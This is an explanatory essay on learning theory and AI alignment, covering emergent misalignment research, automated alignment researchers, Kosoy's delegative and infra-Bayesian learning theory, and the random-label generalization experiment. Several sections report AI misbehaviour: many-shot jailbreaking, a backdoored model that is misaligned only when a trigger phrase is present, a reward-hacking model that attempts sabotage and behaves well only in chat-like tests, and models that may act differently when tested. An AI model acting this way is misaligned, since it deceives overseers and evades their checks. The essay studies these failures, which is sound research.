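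AISI doesn't assume that all of these gaps matter. For each one, it wants either a good theoretical understanding or "reasonable assurance" that the gap is inconsequential. This position tolerates unexplained gaps as long as someone checks that they don't matter. For example, an engineer can use a learning rate that nobody can explain, provided the choice doesn't affect whether the model deceives people.

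The agenda is harsher about explanations of failures outside the training distribution. One example is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B can't say what B is. Another is many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, until the model complies too. According to AISI, most current explanations of such failures are "post-hoc stories", such as that the model relied on a brittle shortcut, rather than quantitative theories that could have predicted the failures.

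This supports the tolerant view up to a point. Theorists who can't predict the failures of existing models are in a weak position to forecast, without an applicable theorem, that a new proposal will fail. But experimenters have the same problem, because a story about why a model behaved well in the last test is no better at predicting the next one. AISI itself concludes that the theory is urgent. Without it, in the agenda's words, developers are working by trial and error while "hoping the attractor we hit is the one we want". (An attractor here is a kind of solution towards which many training runs converge.)

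### Emergent misalignment

The gaps in the theory would matter less if practitioners could reliably predict how models generalize. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) came upon a result that suggests practitioners can't. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Then they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

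On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. On a wider set of questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the model's rate was about 6%. Another model graded the answers for alignment and coherence, so that gibberish wouldn't count as misalignment.

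A comparison model trained on secure code stayed aligned. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the flaws to teach a security class. It also gave almost no misaligned answers. So insecure code alone doesn't produce the effect, and what the code implies about the assistant's intentions seems to matter.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues soon reproduced the effect with different data in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, nearly all of them coherent, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. Betley and colleagues published a new version of their study in *Nature* in January 2026, reporting rates as high as 50% for some models.

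No theorem of learning theory predicted this result or rules it out. A generalization bound for the 6,000 examples would cover further coding requests from the same source. Many rules agree on those requests but differ on other inputs, and the bound does not determine which of them the network will learn. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) mentions a survey, carried out before the original study appeared, in which experts also failed to predict the result. Their informal expectation that narrow training has narrow effects was as unreliable as the belief that big models overfit.

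Experimenters made progress once they knew about the effect. Soligo and her colleagues showed that a model can learn only the narrow lesson, such as giving bad medical advice, if training penalizes changes to its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, it learns to be harmful in general. This general solution fits the data with a smaller change to the parameters and is more stable when they are perturbed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of activity inside the network, associated with a "toxic persona", that helps predict whether a model will show the effect. They could restore good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples.

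These explanations came after the fact, like the ones AISI complains about, but they also make testable claims. Soligo and her colleagues, for example, make a claim about inductive bias that someone could test on a new dataset before looking at the model's answers. Experimenters who produce such claims are also doing some of the theorists' work. But the case is evidence against replacing theory with practitioners' intuitions, since no one knew to look for the effect until Betley's team found it by accident.

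### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Experiments can work very well when researchers know what to look for, even if AI systems run them. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that, with little human help, reduced failures in language models such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias. A few months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported results for ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks.

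The researchers in this study were agents based on Claude, Anthropic's language model. For each failure, the agents proposed training methods and data to improve a target model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general ability. They used the results to refine their methods.

Chen and colleagues measure success by how much "safety headroom" a method closes, where headroom is the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. If a model scores 60 out of 100 before training and 94 afterwards, the method has closed 34 of the 40 missing points, or 85%. Anthropic gives the same figure for the automated researchers' work on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. According to the paper, the comparison is with ideas from experienced researchers. If those ideas didn't go through as many rounds of testing and revision, part of the difference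 reflects persistence more than insight. Still, the agents did no better when they started from human ideas, which suggests that a lack of expert guidance wasn't holding them back.

An agent that tries many methods and keeps the best can overfit a benchmark, much as a learner overfits its data. Learning theory is useful here because the finite-class bound without realizability applies to choosing among methods as well as among rules. If someone fixes 1,000 methods in advance and scores each of them right or wrong on the same random questions, about 2,400 questions are enough to pick, with 99% probability, a method whose accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best. But the automated researchers designed their later methods in light of earlier scores, so this bound doesn't apply directly. The usual remedy is to test the final method on data not used in the search.

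In tests of this sort by Chen and colleagues, the best methods also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimized. They held up in Petri, a tool that simulates long adversarial conversations to bring out bad behaviour, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the target. This is decent evidence that the agents had found more than tricks for particular test questions. It also supports the claim that people can fix a failure without a theory of why it occurs.

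The word "well-characterized" in the paper's title is an important limit, because people had already named and could measure all ten failures. The researchers' blog post about the study has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Before 2025, no one could have set the agents to work on emergent misalignment, because there was no benchmark for it. The study also can't show whether a method would work on a model that recognizes tests and behaves differently during them, since every measure of success was a test. A model 4.7 times larger is also a modest extrapolation if the worry is about systems with new kinds of ability.

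### Tests of today's systems and claims about later ones

Kosoy's argument about extrapolation applies to all of this evidence, and some experimental results support her. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger phrase. The model often gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present but did so less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

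A similar problem can arise without any trigger. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. The model went on to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. After standard safety training on chat prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when it carried out tasks by itself as an agent. Results for a single agent may not carry over to a group either. Another Anthropic study found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

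Shah gave the main empiricist reply some years earlier, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He argued that if AI improves gradually, systems are likely to fail in less serious ways before they fail in ways that cause extinction, and developers can correct the earlier failures. He expected people to learn from those failures rather than just patch the surface problem and redeploy, though he was fairly confident that several people would disagree with him about this.

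Experiments have also revealed remedies that few people would have thought of. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but no longer became misaligned in other ways. This supports Shah's reply, because the remedy addresses how the model generalizes, not just the particular bad behaviour that someone noticed.

Shah's reply also assumes that small failures will come first and that developers will notice them. This is plausible for a system that fails through clumsiness or misunderstanding, but much less so for a deceptive network like the one Hubinger described, which could behave well until a failure was too large to correct. Experimenters can look for signs of such deception in current models, which may help them learn how training produces it.

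## The case for revising the theory

A deceptive network that behaves well until it can do irreparable harm is a problem for experimenters. Most theories of learning agents handle it no better, because they assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. Researchers in agent foundations, which studies idealized models of capable agents, think the theory is at fault in cases like this. They think some of its standard assumptions are false of any real-world agent, so a proposal that violates them may be sound. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) claimed in its technical research agenda that designing an aligned system smarter than humans requires theory that designing a misaligned one does not. If that's right, developers could build dangerous systems by improving methods that already work, without the missing theory.

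Much of this work starts from AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, meaning every program that could be producing its observations. Under its starting weights, called the Solomonoff prior, a program's weight halves with each extra bit of length, so simpler environments count for more. After each observation, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the programs that predicted it well, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI is optimal only on average over its prior and may do badly in a particular environment. Kosoy wants guarantees that hold in each environment separately, and AIXI has problems providing them that unlimited computing power doesn't solve.

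### Irreversible choices

Suppose an agent has to choose between actions A and B, and the choice is final. In one world, A leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and B leads to a reward of 0. In the other world, the rewards are reversed. The agent has no information about which world it is in.

Let p be the probability that the agent's policy chooses A. Over T steps, the best policy for either world earns T. In the first world, the agent earns pT on average, so its expected regret is (1 − p)T. In the second world, its expected regret is pT. The two regrets add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more, whatever p is.

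A useful regret bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the agent gains experience. Here, the average loss in one of the worlds never falls below half the available reward. The agent can tell the worlds apart only by making the choice. The class contains only two hypotheses and one of them is true, so the difficulty doesn't come from a large class or a failure of realizability.

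*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar example and describes two common ways to avoid the problem. Some theorists assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes. If the environment resets after each episode, the agent can try A once and lose at most one episode. Without resets, theorists can still define regret by comparing each episode with the best the agent could have done from the state in which that episode began. Once the agent is in a trap, it can do no better, so its regret stops growing. Kosoy points out that algorithms with this kind of guarantee for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. That may be acceptable in a video game, but not for an AI that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery, unless a simulation is faithful enough to train it safely.

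The problem is more common when an agent shares its environment with people or other AI systems. The agent usually can't erase what they remember about it, so in most shared environments some of its actions are irreversible.

### Password games

Some environments without traps are still hard to learn. Kosoy's agenda describes a game in which an agent enters a password into a terminal, one bit at a time. If the password is wrong, the terminal clears and the agent starts again. If it is right, the agent gets a reward of 1 on every step while it stays logged in. Nothing in the game is irreversible, and an agent that knew the password could always reach the reward quickly.

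The rules of the game are short, so most of its description is the password, which the agent can find only by guessing. A 40-bit password has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so finding it takes about 550 billion attempts on average, and each further bit doubles that number. A regret bound therefore can't grow modestly with the length of the description, for instance with its square, even though the agent has only those few bits to learn.

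Kosoy attributes this to the form of the guarantee, because no agent could do better. She suggests splitting an environment's description into a structured part, which an agent can infer from patterns, and a random part, which it can find only by trial and error. The regret could then grow exponentially only with the random part, and polynomially with the structured part. For a world with 10,000 bits of regularities and a 40-bit password, the exponential factor would be around 2^40 instead of 2^10,040. In 2023 she presented this as a bound one could hope for and had not proved it.

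### Worlds that contain the agent

A more basic reason realizability fails is that an agent is a small part of its world, so it can't simulate the whole world exactly. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) adds that any family of models that included an exact description of physical law would be intractably large.

The problem is worse when the environment contains other agents of similar ability. If Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, Alice's simulation of Bob has to contain a simulation of Alice, which contains another simulation of Bob, and so on without end. AIXI has a version of this problem. It considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so the environments it considers don't include one with a second AIXI.

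Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a solution for agents that can consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Kosoy objects that many such oracles exist and that the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, as if someone had coordinated their designs.

A more conventional approach accepts that no model is exactly right and adds a term to the regret bound proportional to the distance between the real environment and the nearest model. Appel and Kosoy object that this typically requires a model that is nearly right everywhere, whereas realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. For example, a driving model that is accurate on dry roads but useless on ice would be bad by this standard, even for a car that never leaves the desert.

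### Delegating risky choices

Kosoy deals with traps by letting the agent ask for help. Clouse had already described this idea in a 1997 paper, under the name "ask for help", but Kosoy believed that hers was the first regret bound for it.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each a joint guess about how the environment responds to actions and how an advisor, typically a person, would behave in it. The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

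Before each action, the agent runs a safety check. If any hypothesis still on its list implies that the advisor would never take the action, the agent lets the advisor act instead and watches what happens. It updates its beliefs after every step and drops any hypothesis whose probability has become too low.

The check relies on the assumption that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, any action that passes the check is one the advisor might really take, so it isn't a trap. Kosoy also assumes that in every state the advisor has at least a small probability ε of taking an optimal action. Otherwise the agent might never find out that the optimal action is safe.

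In the example with two worlds, the advisor would always choose A in the first and B in the second. Each action therefore fails the check under one of the hypotheses, so the agent delegates. If the advisor chooses A, the agent learns it is in the first world and has lost nothing, whereas an agent without an advisor would risk an expected regret of T/2.

Kosoy's agent is similar to Cohen et al.'s imitation learner, which also asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree, but Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor. In an environment without traps, even an advisor who acts at random would qualify, and the agent would still learn to act well.

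Kosoy proves bounds in terms of h, the number of steps the agent effectively plans ahead. (The paper discounts rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, and h is 1/(1 − γ).) The regret grows no faster than h^(3/4), and the number of delegations no faster than h^(1/4). For a horizon of 100 million steps, the bounds are a million for regret and a hundred for delegations, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the problem.

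Those factors can be enormous. For a list of N hypotheses, the regret bound that holds in every world separately includes a factor of N^(3/2), so it is vacuous until the horizon exceeds roughly N^6 steps. With 1,000 hypotheses, that is 10^18 steps, or about 32,000 years at a million steps per second. A bound on the average regret over all the hypotheses becomes informative after roughly N² steps, or a million steps for the same list. Both estimates ignore the theorem's other factors. Like the imitation learner's theorems, these bounds are more useful for explaining why the method can work than for predicting how well it will perform.

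The theorem also keeps several assumptions that are false in the real world. It requires the true hypothesis to be on the list and the environment to have finitely many states. In a discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes's account of her work, Kosoy explains that she deliberately makes as many simplifying assumptions as she needs, provided some of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them once she has a solution. For example, one of her other delegative schemes requires the user to take the best action more often than any other, while delegative reinforcement learning only requires the user to take it sometimes and to avoid traps.

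### Sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism, with its hypotheses that describe only part of the world, is a repair for nonrealizability. In Appel and Kosoy's version, a hypothesis gives each action a set of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. The set has to be convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members. The value of an action is its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set. For a set Ψ and a reward f, this is

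E_Ψ[f] = the minimum of E_μ[f] over all distributions μ in Ψ

and the agent aims for the action with the highest value.

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent can bet on heads or tails, with a prize of 1 for a correct bet, or take a safe payment of 0.35. A bet on heads guarantees an expected reward of 0.4, because the worst case is a 0.4 chance of heads. A bet on tails guarantees only 0.2, because its worst case is a 0.8 chance of heads. The agent therefore bets on heads, but it would take the safe payment if that were 0.45. A Bayesian who considered every chance between 0.4 and 0.8 equally likely would value a bet on heads at 0.6 and turn down the 0.45.

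The Bayesian in this example assumes that the coin's bias is fixed and tries to learn it. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows the chance of heads to change from toss to toss, as long as it stays within the range. The hypothesis would still be true if the coin's owner kept adjusting the coin within that range, in response to the agent's earlier bets, to win money from the agent.

Each action has its own set in this framework, so the chance of heads may be 0.4 if the agent bets on heads and 0.8 if it bets on tails. This matters for the calculation because, if the chance had to be the same for both bets, the agent could guarantee itself 0.5 by flipping a fair coin of its own to choose its bet.

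Appel and Kosoy give the example of a self-driving car. Physics and common driving habits allow fairly precise predictions about much of the traffic, but some drivers are idiosyncratic, and the objects the car's sensors detect vary from place to place in complicated ways. A conventional model has to assign a probability to every possible surprise. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can predict braking distances precisely and only set limits on what other drivers might do, so it has a much better chance of being true.

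Planning for the worst case makes an agent cautious. It will pass up good opportunities whenever its hypotheses allow for a bad outcome, even one that is very unlikely in reality. A hypothesis that rules out nothing is certainly true but useless, because it gives the agent no guarantee to aim for. How well this approach works therefore depends on whether the agent's hypothesis class includes some that are both true and informative about what matters.

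### The 2025 regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy also had to change the definition of regret. When an environment may act against the agent, the usual benchmark is the best action in hindsight, but earlier work had shown that regret measured against it can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Appel and Kosoy instead use the reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. If the best guarantee is v per round, the regret over T rounds is vT minus the agent's expected total reward, in the worst environment that fits the hypothesis.

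For the coin, the benchmark over 1,000 tosses is 400 wins. If the coin actually lands heads 70% of the time, an agent that always bets on heads wins about 700 times, far more than the benchmark. Suppose the class also includes the hypothesis that the chance of heads lies between 0.6 and 0.8. This hypothesis is also true, and it guarantees 600 wins. An agent with low regret for every hypothesis in the class must therefore come close to 600, even though the vaguer hypothesis guarantees only 400.

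The bounds assume that at least one hypothesis is true in this weaker sense, meaning that the environment always stays within the limits that hypothesis sets. They also assume that the agent knows how its reward depends on its actions and observations, and that each hypothesis sets the same limits in every round.

The algorithm repeatedly estimates how the environment will respond to each action. It then looks for a way of acting that either earns nearly as much as the hypotheses promise or produces evidence against some of them. A quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, written dec(ε) here, measures how difficult this is. Roughly speaking, it is the reward per round that an agent may have to give up when the hypotheses are so similar that its observations hardly distinguish them, with ε as the measure of similarity. The main bound is

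regret ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

Here β limits the total squared error of the estimates and α limits how much they overstate the reward in total. Each limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For a finite class H, Appel and Kosoy prove that β can be as low as ln(2|H|/δ), so the number of hypotheses matters only through its logarithm, as in the papaya theorem. With a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, β is about 19, and α is about 470 over 10,000 rounds.

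If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and α and β grow slowly enough, regret grows more slowly than T. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^q for any q less than 1. So the coefficient largely determines which classes are learnable, even though the upper and lower bounds don't match exactly.

Appel and Kosoy apply this to an agent that acts in T episodes of H steps each, with S possible states and A possible actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they get a regret bound of H√(S³AT), compared with H²(SAT²)^(1/3) in earlier work. The new bound grows with √T instead of T^(2/3), but it depends much more heavily on the number of states, and the apparent gain in H comes entirely from an extra assumption about how much reward an episode can contain. With rewards on the same scale, the new bound is better only after roughly S⁷A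 episodes, which is 20 million for a problem with 10 states and two actions.

The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and no one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows with √T in this setting. The bounds also don't cover traps, because the agent gets a fresh start in every episode, and in the general framework nothing it does can reduce what a true hypothesis guarantees in later rounds. Delegative reinforcement learning handles traps but requires one of the agent's hypotheses to be exactly true. An agent in the real world would need a guarantee that holds even when there are traps and none of its hypotheses is exactly true.

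### Logical induction

The part of the algorithm that makes estimates works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with a share of the total wealth, who bets whenever the market's odds differ from the hypothesis's. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds were often badly wrong, the bettor for a true hypothesis would keep winning until it owned more than the total wealth, which is impossible. The total error must therefore be limited.

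The market also includes a pessimistic bettor, which wins if the odds overstate the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis implies only that the reward for some action is at least 0.7. If the reward is actually 0.8 and the market predicts 0.9, the prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against it. The pessimistic bettor does, and its winnings limit how long the market can keep overestimating the reward.

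Appel and Kosoy drew this idea partly from logical induction, an earlier revision by Scott Garrabrant, Jessica Taylor and three colleagues. Standard probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. The probability that a very distant digit of π is a 7 must therefore be either 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of π. A reasoner without the time to compute the digit would more sensibly say 10%.

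A logical inductor assigns a price between 0 and 1 to every mathematical statement and revises the prices each day, as a separate process slowly proves theorems. Each price works like the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The traders in this market are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. The inductor must set prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

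Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this requirement, and that many kinds of good reasoning follow from it. The program's prices converge over time and are logically consistent in the limit. If a quickly computable pattern picks out a series of theorems, the program learns to give them high prices well before anyone proves them individually. If no fast strategy can predict the digits of π better than chance, the price of the claim that a particular distant digit is 7 ends up close to 10%. However, the program is far too slow to be practical, and the results describe what happens eventually, without useful limits on how long it takes.

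Like infra-Bayesianism, logical induction removes an assumption that no real reasoner satisfies. But it is a theory of what to believe, and an agent also has to decide what to do when some actions are irreversible.

### The 2018 discussion

When Kosoy first set out her agenda in 2018, she acknowledged that delegation raises the question of how the advisor learned to avoid traps. People learn about many dangers from earlier generations, but humanity as a whole has had no advisor. She suggested that humanity survived mainly because its environment was favourable. A small group can't easily lead everyone into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. Human history would then be a little like learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. She added that this did not make her optimistic about humanity's chances of surviving AI.

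In the comments, Jessica Taylor objected that people also avoid traps by thinking. People could see the danger of nuclear war without having to fight one, and governments restricted CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because of scientific knowledge that no one person could have gained in a lifetime. Taylor argued that even if people learn the principles of good thinking from experience, those principles generalize better than learning theory can prove.

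Kosoy replied that by "learning" she meant only that the agent doesn't know its environment at the start. An agent that reasons its way around a trap counts as learning in this sense. But no amount of reasoning helps in the example with two worlds, so a theory still has to specify what kind of world allows intelligence to succeed. She suggested a layered world, where agents can use what they learned from previous layers to explore each layer safely. She also thought CFCs were weak evidence against her, because governments acted only after some of the damage was apparent.

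Taylor wasn't satisfied, and considered an agent that gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be good, for example because it would eliminate other destructive technologies. If the agent picks a hypothesis at random and acts on it, as some of the algorithms Kosoy had mentioned do, it would start a war in 5% of its learning intervals. Kosoy expected the agent to discard this hypothesis before acting on it, but only sketched why. In the delegative version, the safety check would prevent the war as long as the advisor would never start one and the agent's list of hypotheses included the truth about the advisor.

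Taylor's more serious objection was that an algorithm that is safe only in favourable environments isn't safe to run in ours, which she didn't expect to meet the required conditions. She would give up on guarantees that hold across a broad class of environments and use something closer to AIXI, with a carefully chosen prior. Kosoy answered that such agents suffer from a problem she called Bayesian paranoia. If an agent thinks it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, it will never lift the arm and so never discover its mistake. Early experimenters with electricity and chemistry didn't know enough to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, yet their optimism turned out well. Kosoy thought a theory of intelligence should explain this success rather than treat it as a coincidence.

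Taylor replied that it was no coincidence, because evolution had selected the priors that worked from among many. But she agreed that Bayesian theory alone doesn't explain why any simple prior works well in our universe, and that this needs explaining. She proposed some general features of the universe that might explain it. Kosoy summarized several of them as the world being effectively reversible for humanity as long as nobody applies too much optimization power to it.

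This last condition makes Taylor's objection stronger. A very capable AI would apply far more optimization power than people have had for most of their history, so the features of the world that protected people in the past might not protect them from the AI. The assumption of a favourable world could explain well why human intelligence works and still be a poor basis for a safety guarantee. Delegation doesn't need the assumption directly, but it needs an advisor who never makes a fatal mistake, and a forgiving environment may be much of the reason human advisors have avoided such mistakes.

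Taylor also questioned whether the advisor would remain competent once the AI had started to change the world. If the AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and hands control to someone who doesn't understand reactors, that person may well do something disastrous. Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning. An AI that takes only actions the advisor might take would then have to keep the diary too, and it couldn't build a reactor without first explaining how reactors work. Taylor thought this amounted to requiring the AI to be transparent, which is a hard problem in itself. Kosoy found it encouraging that transparency followed from her framework with only mild further assumptions. She added the diary to her agenda and credited the discussion with Taylor, but noted that the idea still needed formal analysis.

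### Effects on practical proposals

There is little sign so far that these revisions have changed how anyone trains or deploys an AI system. The algorithms with proofs are too slow or too limited for that, and the most practical idea among them, asking a person before taking a risky step, didn't come from the new theory. Kosoy herself has made modest claims for some of the results. Her master's thesis proves regret bounds for an infra-Bayesian version of a standard decision problem, and she wrote that it mattered mainly because it improved the understanding of such bounds and increased confidence that the approach is viable.

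The revisions have led to at least one new theoretical proposal. In what Kosoy now calls computational superimitation, an AI would work out which agents exist in its world, identify its user among them, infer the user's goals from how the user would act, and pursue those goals more effectively than the user could. The AI would rely only on the user as they were before it began to influence them, so that it would gain nothing by manipulating them. The scheme uses an extension of infra-Bayesianism to define which computations, and therefore which agents, the universe contains. When Kosoy described it in 2023, it was informal, and several of the theories it depends on were unfinished.

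The revisions also don't yet fill the gaps that UK AISI lists in the theory of how networks train and generalize. Other theorists work on those more directly, for example in singular learning theory. Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning already relies on something like the prior she is looking for in her own theory, which would be simple and require little computation. If someone could show that, her results might begin to apply to existing systems. The work on traps already gives developers a specific check for any regret bound offered as evidence of safety, which is whether the bound assumes that the system can start again after a disaster.

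## Whether deep learning refuted learning theory

Deep learning became the dominant approach to AI while the available generalization bounds for large networks were vacuous. People who tolerate conflict with theory can cite this history to argue that engineers were right not to wait for a theorem. Those who want to revise the theory can argue that it failed its biggest test, and those who demand theoretical support can answer that no theorem turned out to be false. These claims concern different parts of the theory, and an experiment from 2016 helps to separate them.

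### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. It has 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained several networks on the correct labels, then trained the same networks on a copy of the data in which they had replaced every label with a random one. These are the results for three of the networks, without any of the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting:

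| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

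With random labels there is nothing to learn, so test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. The networks memorized the random labels surprisingly easily. Zhang and colleagues hadn't changed the size of the networks or the training settings, and training took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories, a network learned 95% of more than a million random labels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels grew.

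Techniques for discouraging overfitting mattered less than many people expected. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. That gain is useful, but most of the network's ability to generalize must come from something else. The number of parameters doesn't explain it either, since the smallest of the three networks, which has one hidden layer, generalizes worst.

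### Why class-based bounds became vacuous

Many classical bounds rely on uniform convergence. A class of rules has this property if, with enough examples, training error is close to true error for every rule in the class at once. More precisely, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|true error of h − training error of h| ≤ ε for every rule h in the class

The guarantee then covers whichever rule the learner picks. The value of ε depends on the class, the number of examples and δ, but not on the labels, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data.

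Such a guarantee is useless for Inception on CIFAR-10. When the labels are random, the network reaches zero training error but has a true error of about 90%, so ε must be at least 0.9. The class and the number of examples are the same when the labels are correct, so ε is the same too. For the network trained on correct labels, the best such guarantee is therefore an error of at most 90%, which is no better than guessing, even though its measured error was about 14%.

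A network does not need to be enormous to have this problem. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n inputs, each consisting of d numbers. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth as many as Inception has.

The networks reached the rules that fit random labels through ordinary training, so the part of the class that training can reach is also very rich. This counts against the reply that training might reach only a small part of the class, and that a bound for this smaller class could still be informative.

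None of this falsified a theorem. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that the classical results guarantee good generalization if the hypothesis class is simple, or if the learner trades some fit to the data for simplicity. Large networks meet neither condition, so the results don't apply to them. The experiment doesn't contradict the lower bounds for rich classes either, because those bounds only show that a learner fails on at least one source of data.

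The experiment undermined the explanation that a network generalizes because its hypothesis class is effectively simple. It also undermined the informal advice to distrust a model with no training errors.

### Nagarajan and Kolter's objection

After 2016, many theorists tried to save uniform convergence by narrowing the class to rules that gradient descent would plausibly find on real data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error. These theorists' bounds typically depend on the size of the weights or on how far the weights have moved from their starting values.

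Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested some of these bounds on networks that recognize handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m grew, test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the networks made about 2.7 times fewer errors, while the bounds became nearly five times larger because the weights moved further during training. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches, but a bound that gets worse with more data clearly fails to capture part of why networks generalize.

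Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that, in some settings, narrowing the class of rules doesn't help, however far it is taken. They kept only the rules that gradient descent produces from typical training sets, all of which have a true error of at most some small ε. Uniform convergence over even this class gives a bound of at least 1 − ε, so if every rule has a true error below 1%, the bound is at least 99%.

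A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose each input contains a weak signal that determines its label, along with thousands of coordinates of random noise. Training picks up the signal, but it also leaves a trace of each example's noise in the weights. These traces hardly affect new inputs, whose noise is unrelated to the noise in the training examples. But if someone reverses the sign of all the noise in the training set, the traces push every example towards the wrong label and may outweigh the signal.

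The reversed set is just as probable as the original, so training on it would typically produce a rule that is nearly perfect in general but wrong on almost every example in the original set. Uniform convergence fails because the class contains this rule, even though the learner would never pick it when trained on the original set.

This doesn't contradict the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if it has uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the theorem concerns the learning problem as a whole, whereas the puzzle about deep networks concerns a particular algorithm and distribution. The proofs also cover simplified settings without explicit penalties on the weights, and Nagarajan and Kolter don't rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes such penalties.

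### Bounds on the solution found

The main alternative is the kind of bound that Wilson relies on, which replaces the size of the class with the prior weight P(h) of the learned rule h. With n examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

If the prior P gives more weight to rules with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the compressed size of the network in bits. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this from one rule to a probability distribution over rules. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how much this distribution differs from the prior. That measure can be much smaller than ln(1/P(h)) if many similar networks would do equally well.

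A compression bound can distinguish true labels from random ones. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten categories contains all the information in those labels, so on average nobody can compress it below about 166,000 bits. The formula then gives an error bound of about 107%, which is vacuous, as it should be. A network that has learned real regularities may compress much further.

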